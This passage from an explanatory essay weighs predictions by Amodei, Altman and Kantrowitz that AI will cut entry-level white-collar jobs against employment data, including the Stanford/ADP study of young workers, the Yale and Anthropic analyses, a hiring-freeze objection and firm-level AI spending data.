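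A more direct check came in November 2026, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee. Epoch AI is only one small employer, and its work is demanding. Still, the six included the strongest public models, a year after GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals on most GDPval tasks. The result suggests that doing a job is still much harder for models than completing well-specified tasks.

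### How Amodei and Altman changed their positions

Amodei repeated his warning in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and gave reasons for expecting AI to differ from earlier automation. AI is improving very quickly, and it can do so many kinds of mental work that people who lose one office job may find AI already doing the similar jobs they would move to. This is a serious objection to the lesson Kantrowitz drew from Amazon, where the vendor managers could become program managers because software wasn't yet doing program management.

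In May 2026 Amodei also invoked the Jevons effect, with his caveat about the speed of AI. A hypothetical example shows why speed matters. Suppose AI doubles output per worker in two years and productivity then stays flat, while demand takes six years to double. After two years, demand has risen by only about 26%, so a firm that had 100 workers needs 63. By the sixth year it needs all 100 again. There is no lasting job loss, but people who graduate in year two look for work when there are the fewest jobs.

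Amodei had therefore kept his forecast but added a way it could turn out wrong. His co-founder Chris Olah said the same month that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

Altman's position shifted more. *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that in August 2025 he expected some classes of jobs to "totally go away." In March 2026, three months after he had reassured Kantrowitz, he said the balance of power between labor and capital changes if it becomes hard to "outwork a GPU" (a chip used to run AI). He predicted a "painful adjustment" over the next few years and said he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it. He also said almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, whether or not AI was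 the reason.

Two months later he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he was "delighted to be wrong" in having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. ITPro's *‘The jobs picture is likely to be very different than we thought’* quotes him rejecting the "jobs apocalypse" that some companies in his field talk about, which sounds like a criticism of Anthropic. Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, reports that automatic replies on Slack and email helped convince him that he had underestimated the "human part" of employment.

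That is weak evidence for a change of mind about the labor market. His observation that the losses hadn't yet come is more useful, but he made it almost exactly a year after Amodei's warning, when the one-to-five-year period had only just begun. It is evidence against the fastest version of the forecast, but we can't infer much from it about 2029.

By September 2026 Altman was talking about people who have ideas but lack the technical skill to carry them out. He told Axios (2026) that a whole generation could now iterate on ideas faster than ever. Kantrowitz similarly expects AI to lead to more work, because it makes possible many projects that nobody could afford before. More work need not lead to more hiring, however. Lichtenberg reported that in March Altman had described entrepreneurs in India trying to build "zero person" startups, with AI writing the software, handling the legal work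 and answering customers.

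## The employment evidence and Kantrowitz's view of how fast jobs will be affected

Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, but employment data already cover the more than three years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They show no mass job loss, but they do show a widening employment gap for young people in the occupations where AI can do the most. Kantrowitz has aired both confident and worried views of what comes next in interviews with the economics writer Noah Smith and the financial journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin.

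### The interviews with Smith and Sorkin

Smith, who writes the Noahpinion blog, was the guest on *Is AI Really Taking Our Jobs?*, a Big Technology Podcast episode released by July 2025. According to the show's description, he disputed the "AI jobs apocalypse" and explained how businesses would have to reorganize before AI's gains appeared in their earnings. The description includes the question of whether AI has yet to have its "electricity moment." Early in the twentieth century, many factories simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came years later, when owners rebuilt the factory floor around many small motors.

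That is a good reason to expect change to be slow, but not necessarily mild. If most companies haven't reorganized yet, stable employment today is weak evidence of how many people they will want once they have.

In Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, Smith later described a study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. They compared unemployment among workers whose jobs are more exposed to AI with unemployment among workers whose jobs are less exposed. They found no detectable difference on three of five measures, and a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points on the other two.

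Sorkin, a CNBC anchor and New York Times columnist who wrote a book on the 1929 crash, was more worried. Kantrowitz published *Andrew Ross Sorkin on the Risk if AI Succeeds* on March 13, 2026, and released the audio five days later as *Are We Screwed If AI Works?* In the episode description, Kantrowitz raises the possibility that AI's success could crash the market through "a labor shock." Sorkin said that if the United States ever returned to the 25% unemployment of 1932, AI would more likely be the cause than a market crash. He said investors have valued AI companies on the assumption of extraordinary productivity, which means growth at much lower cost, and that "we are the cost" companies would cut.

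Sorkin didn't expect mass unemployment to last forever, but thought there could be a painful transition. His example was a contract he had to sign while promoting his book. He would once have paid a lawyer a few hundred dollars, perhaps a thousand, to review it. Instead, ChatGPT found the problems, marked up the text and drafted a cover letter. Kantrowitz replied that Sorkin could use the time he saved to write another article or research a television segment, but Sorkin said he was "now not employing more people."

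Both were right about this case. Sorkin gets more done with the same staff, as Kantrowitz predicts businesses will, and the lawyer loses a fee. A survey of only the businesses that use AI would show the outcome Kantrowitz predicts but not the lawyer's lost fee.

### Kantrowitz's own view of timing

Kantrowitz told Sorkin he was "skeptical that AI is going to cause this wave of mass unemployment." He suggested that if AI could do the jobs of 20% of the workforce, production would also boom and help the economy grow. Sorkin answered that there would always be more to do, and that the real question was who would have the money to pay for it.

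Kantrowitz's main evidence was software engineering. He said AI was more sophisticated at coding than at anything else, but "we're definitely not seeing a wave of layoffs of software engineers ..." Sorkin was willing to take the same side of the bet if the technology stayed where it was, but asked what would happen in two years. Kantrowitz didn't give a date, but wondered whether businesses, which had lacked the labor until then, would "go after their roadmap in a way they've never been able to before."

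Kantrowitz offered no timetable, and his central prediction had hardly changed since the August 2023 article or the debate with Wenger, but he had changed his opinion of the tools. The 2023 article quoted someone who said AI could do about one task before a person had to check it. By March 2026, Kantrowitz had watched Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, build software on its own. He expected "real disruption" in accounting, where an agent could probably follow a region's rules and balance the books. He also said the robot employee was "going to be a thing."

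Kantrowitz also discussed the subject in his weekly news episodes with Ranjan Roy of the newsletter Margins. Big Technology Podcast's listing for that month includes a segment on Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's comments about jobs.

Kantrowitz did not name a study when he made the point about engineers. The Smith episode came out before the best-known research on young workers, which Stanford economists first published in August 2025. He did not rely on the studies below in these interviews, so they serve as an independent test of his view.

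### AI exposure and the Stanford payroll data

AI exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or assist with. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In one common score, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. For example, a job with ten equally weighted tasks, four of the first kind and two of the second, would score (4 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 10, or 0.5. A high score doesn't show whether anyone uses AI in the job, or whether it helps the worker or replaces them.

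In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) combined this score with records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

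More than half of the 19% shortfall is an actual decline in employment, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm, so those figures aren't comparable with the 19%.

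Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. A company could therefore keep the same number of people and get more done, as Kantrowitz predicts, while hiring fewer graduates and more experienced staff.

The decline also came through hiring. The gap in hiring rates between the two kinds of occupation opened after 2022, while the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in both, and at least as much in the most exposed. Kantrowitz was looking for layoffs, and these data are consistent with his view that there was no wave of them, but layoff counts don't include people who were never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one partial exception, a study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California.

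Software engineering as a whole fits his account fairly well. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly. Job postings for developers had risen faster than those for other occupations over the past year. Layoff announcements look worse. Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* reports that tech companies announced 81,747 job cuts in the first quarter of 2026, when Kantrowitz spoke to Sorkin, and that companies attributed nearly half of them to AI. But companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts, and many of the people they lay off aren't engineers.

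The type of AI use seems to matter. Anthropic classifies requests to Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of exposure to the first kind of use, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Exposure to the second kind was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This difference is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because the effects of a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously depend on how people use AI.

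### How firm the 19% is

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth at firms they could follow back to 2018. They also checked whether other differences between occupations might explain the gap among 22- to 25-year-olds.

| Held constant | Employment gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
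|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, but controlling for education halves it. With all three factors held constant, the estimate is less than one and a half standard errors from zero, so chance could account for it. The importance of this result depends on why education is related to the decline. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling, education is a rival explanation and the lower figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI is best at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, holding education constant removes part of that effect.

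The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the second figure isn't distinguishable from zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs. The survey comparison leaves out the last year and a half of the decline, but even so, applying the 19% to all young Americans isn't justified.

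### Why the national figures look calm

In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, found no discernible disruption to the broader labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reports that the lab looked at how workers were distributed across occupations and found a pattern similar to that of the early years of the PC and the internet. An update with data through March 2026 found no statistically significant drop in employment in the sectors most exposed to AI, according to Particle.news.

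The Yale and Stanford findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs removes at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.6%, of all employment. Growth elsewhere can easily offset that. And if a company replaces a departing 24-year-old developer with a 40-year-old one, the mix of occupations doesn't change.

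In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a conclusion similar to Yale's. In an essay drawing on 18 months of the company's research, he wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, reports that McCrory compared workers by the share of their tasks that people use Claude to automate, and found that unemployment had not worsened for the more exposed workers relative to the rest. McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors.

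McCrory didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. His forecast is more precise than Kantrowitz's and contradicts the early end of the range that McCrory's chief executive gave. SIEPR found much the same using a different measure of exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment had risen 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed.

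However, unemployment by occupation is a poor measure of how many people can't get a first job, because government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked doesn't count as an unemployed accountant or programmer. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. McCrory noted that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had softened over the past year, so he disagrees with the Stanford economists less than the headlines suggest.

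### The hiring-freeze objection

The most detailed challenge to the Stanford study came from Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, which, like Anthropic, sells AI. In *Looking for the Ladder*, published in January 2026, they argued that the decline began too early for AI to be the cause. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's technology to outside developers only that March, and didn't release a business version of ChatGPT until August. Job postings in the most exposed occupations had peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, more than six months before ChatGPT's release.

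They also showed how a hiring slowdown can make it look as if employers are singling out young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody for a year but lay nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the 22–25 band, and no 22-year-olds enter it, so the band shrinks by 25%, from 400 workers to 300. The next band, ages 26 to 30, loses its 30-year-olds but gains the former 25-year-olds, so it still has 500.

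This is a problem for any study of a narrow age band, but it doesn't by itself explain why exposed jobs did worse than others. An equal hiring freeze would shrink both groups by 25%. To produce a gap, hiring would have to fall further in the exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet say it did, because those jobs cluster in sectors such as information and finance that suffer when borrowing gets expensive.

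A single hiring freeze also doesn't produce a gap that keeps growing. If employers in the example go back to hiring 100 people aged 22 each year, the age band stays at 300 while the missing year-group moves up through it, then returns to 400 four years after the freeze ends. But the Stanford gap grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, so hiring in exposed jobs must have stayed weak relative to other jobs long after 2022.

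The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They reported that the most AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little AI exposure. But they conceded part of the point about timing. Once they accounted for overall changes in employment at each firm, the decline became notable only in 2024, and they agreed that other factors probably explained some of the earlier fall.

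Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed the aging argument in their August revision. They found that workers were aging out of the age band at about the same rate as before, and that firms had cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than normal replacement could explain. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

Neither side has a complete answer. The interest-rate measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices. The Stanford group reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that improvements to its data had made its firm-level estimates, which supported the 2024 starting date, more sensitive to technical choices. Even so, Iscenko and Curto Millet's explanation fits 2022 and 2023 much better than the past year, when the gap widened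 after rates had come down.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR cites research that found negative effects on the hiring of young AI-exposed workers in the United Kingdom, beginning in 2022. In Denmark, Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Emilie Vestergaard also found that early-career employment declined. But according to Iscenko and Curto Millet, the Danish analysis showed that AI wasn't the cause, and workplaces that adopted AI didn't change how many jobs they created or cut.

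### Companies that spend the most on AI

Exposure studies compare occupations, whereas Kantrowitz predicts what companies will do after they adopt AI. The payments company Ramp and the workforce research firm Revelio Labs tested his prediction more directly by comparing AI spending and headcount at more than 21,000 US firms from early 2021 to early 2026. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that entry-level headcount grew 12% at the firms that invested most in AI. Humlum told OPB that if AI were replacing entry-level jobs, firms that use it heavily should be hiring fewer people.

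This study is the most favorable evidence for Kantrowitz, but growing companies have more money to spend on AI and more reason to hire, so AI may not have caused the hiring. The companies that adopted AI might have grown even faster without it, or they might have taken work from rivals that then cut staff. Technology firms are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers. The study is evidence against the idea that companies normally shrink when they adopt AI, but it is much weaker evidence on whether adoption causes growth.

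### The pace so far

Stanford and ADP now publish monthly figures. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI shrank 3.8% in the year to April 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*. At that rate it would take about 18 years to halve. To halve between June 2026 and May 2030, when Amodei's period ends, it would have to shrink about 16% a year, roughly four times as fast. These jobs aren't identical to the entry-level white-collar jobs Amodei had in mind, but they overlap enough for a rough comparison.

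The rate could rise, because most companies have barely started using AI. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau estimate that about 20% of US firms use it, and a survey in which 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. Companies bought PCs throughout the 1980s, but measurable economic returns came only in the late 1990s, after they had retrained staff and reorganized. AI agents may spare companies the three years Amazon spent on its own software, but managers still have to decide who does what afterwards, which is the delay Smith described.
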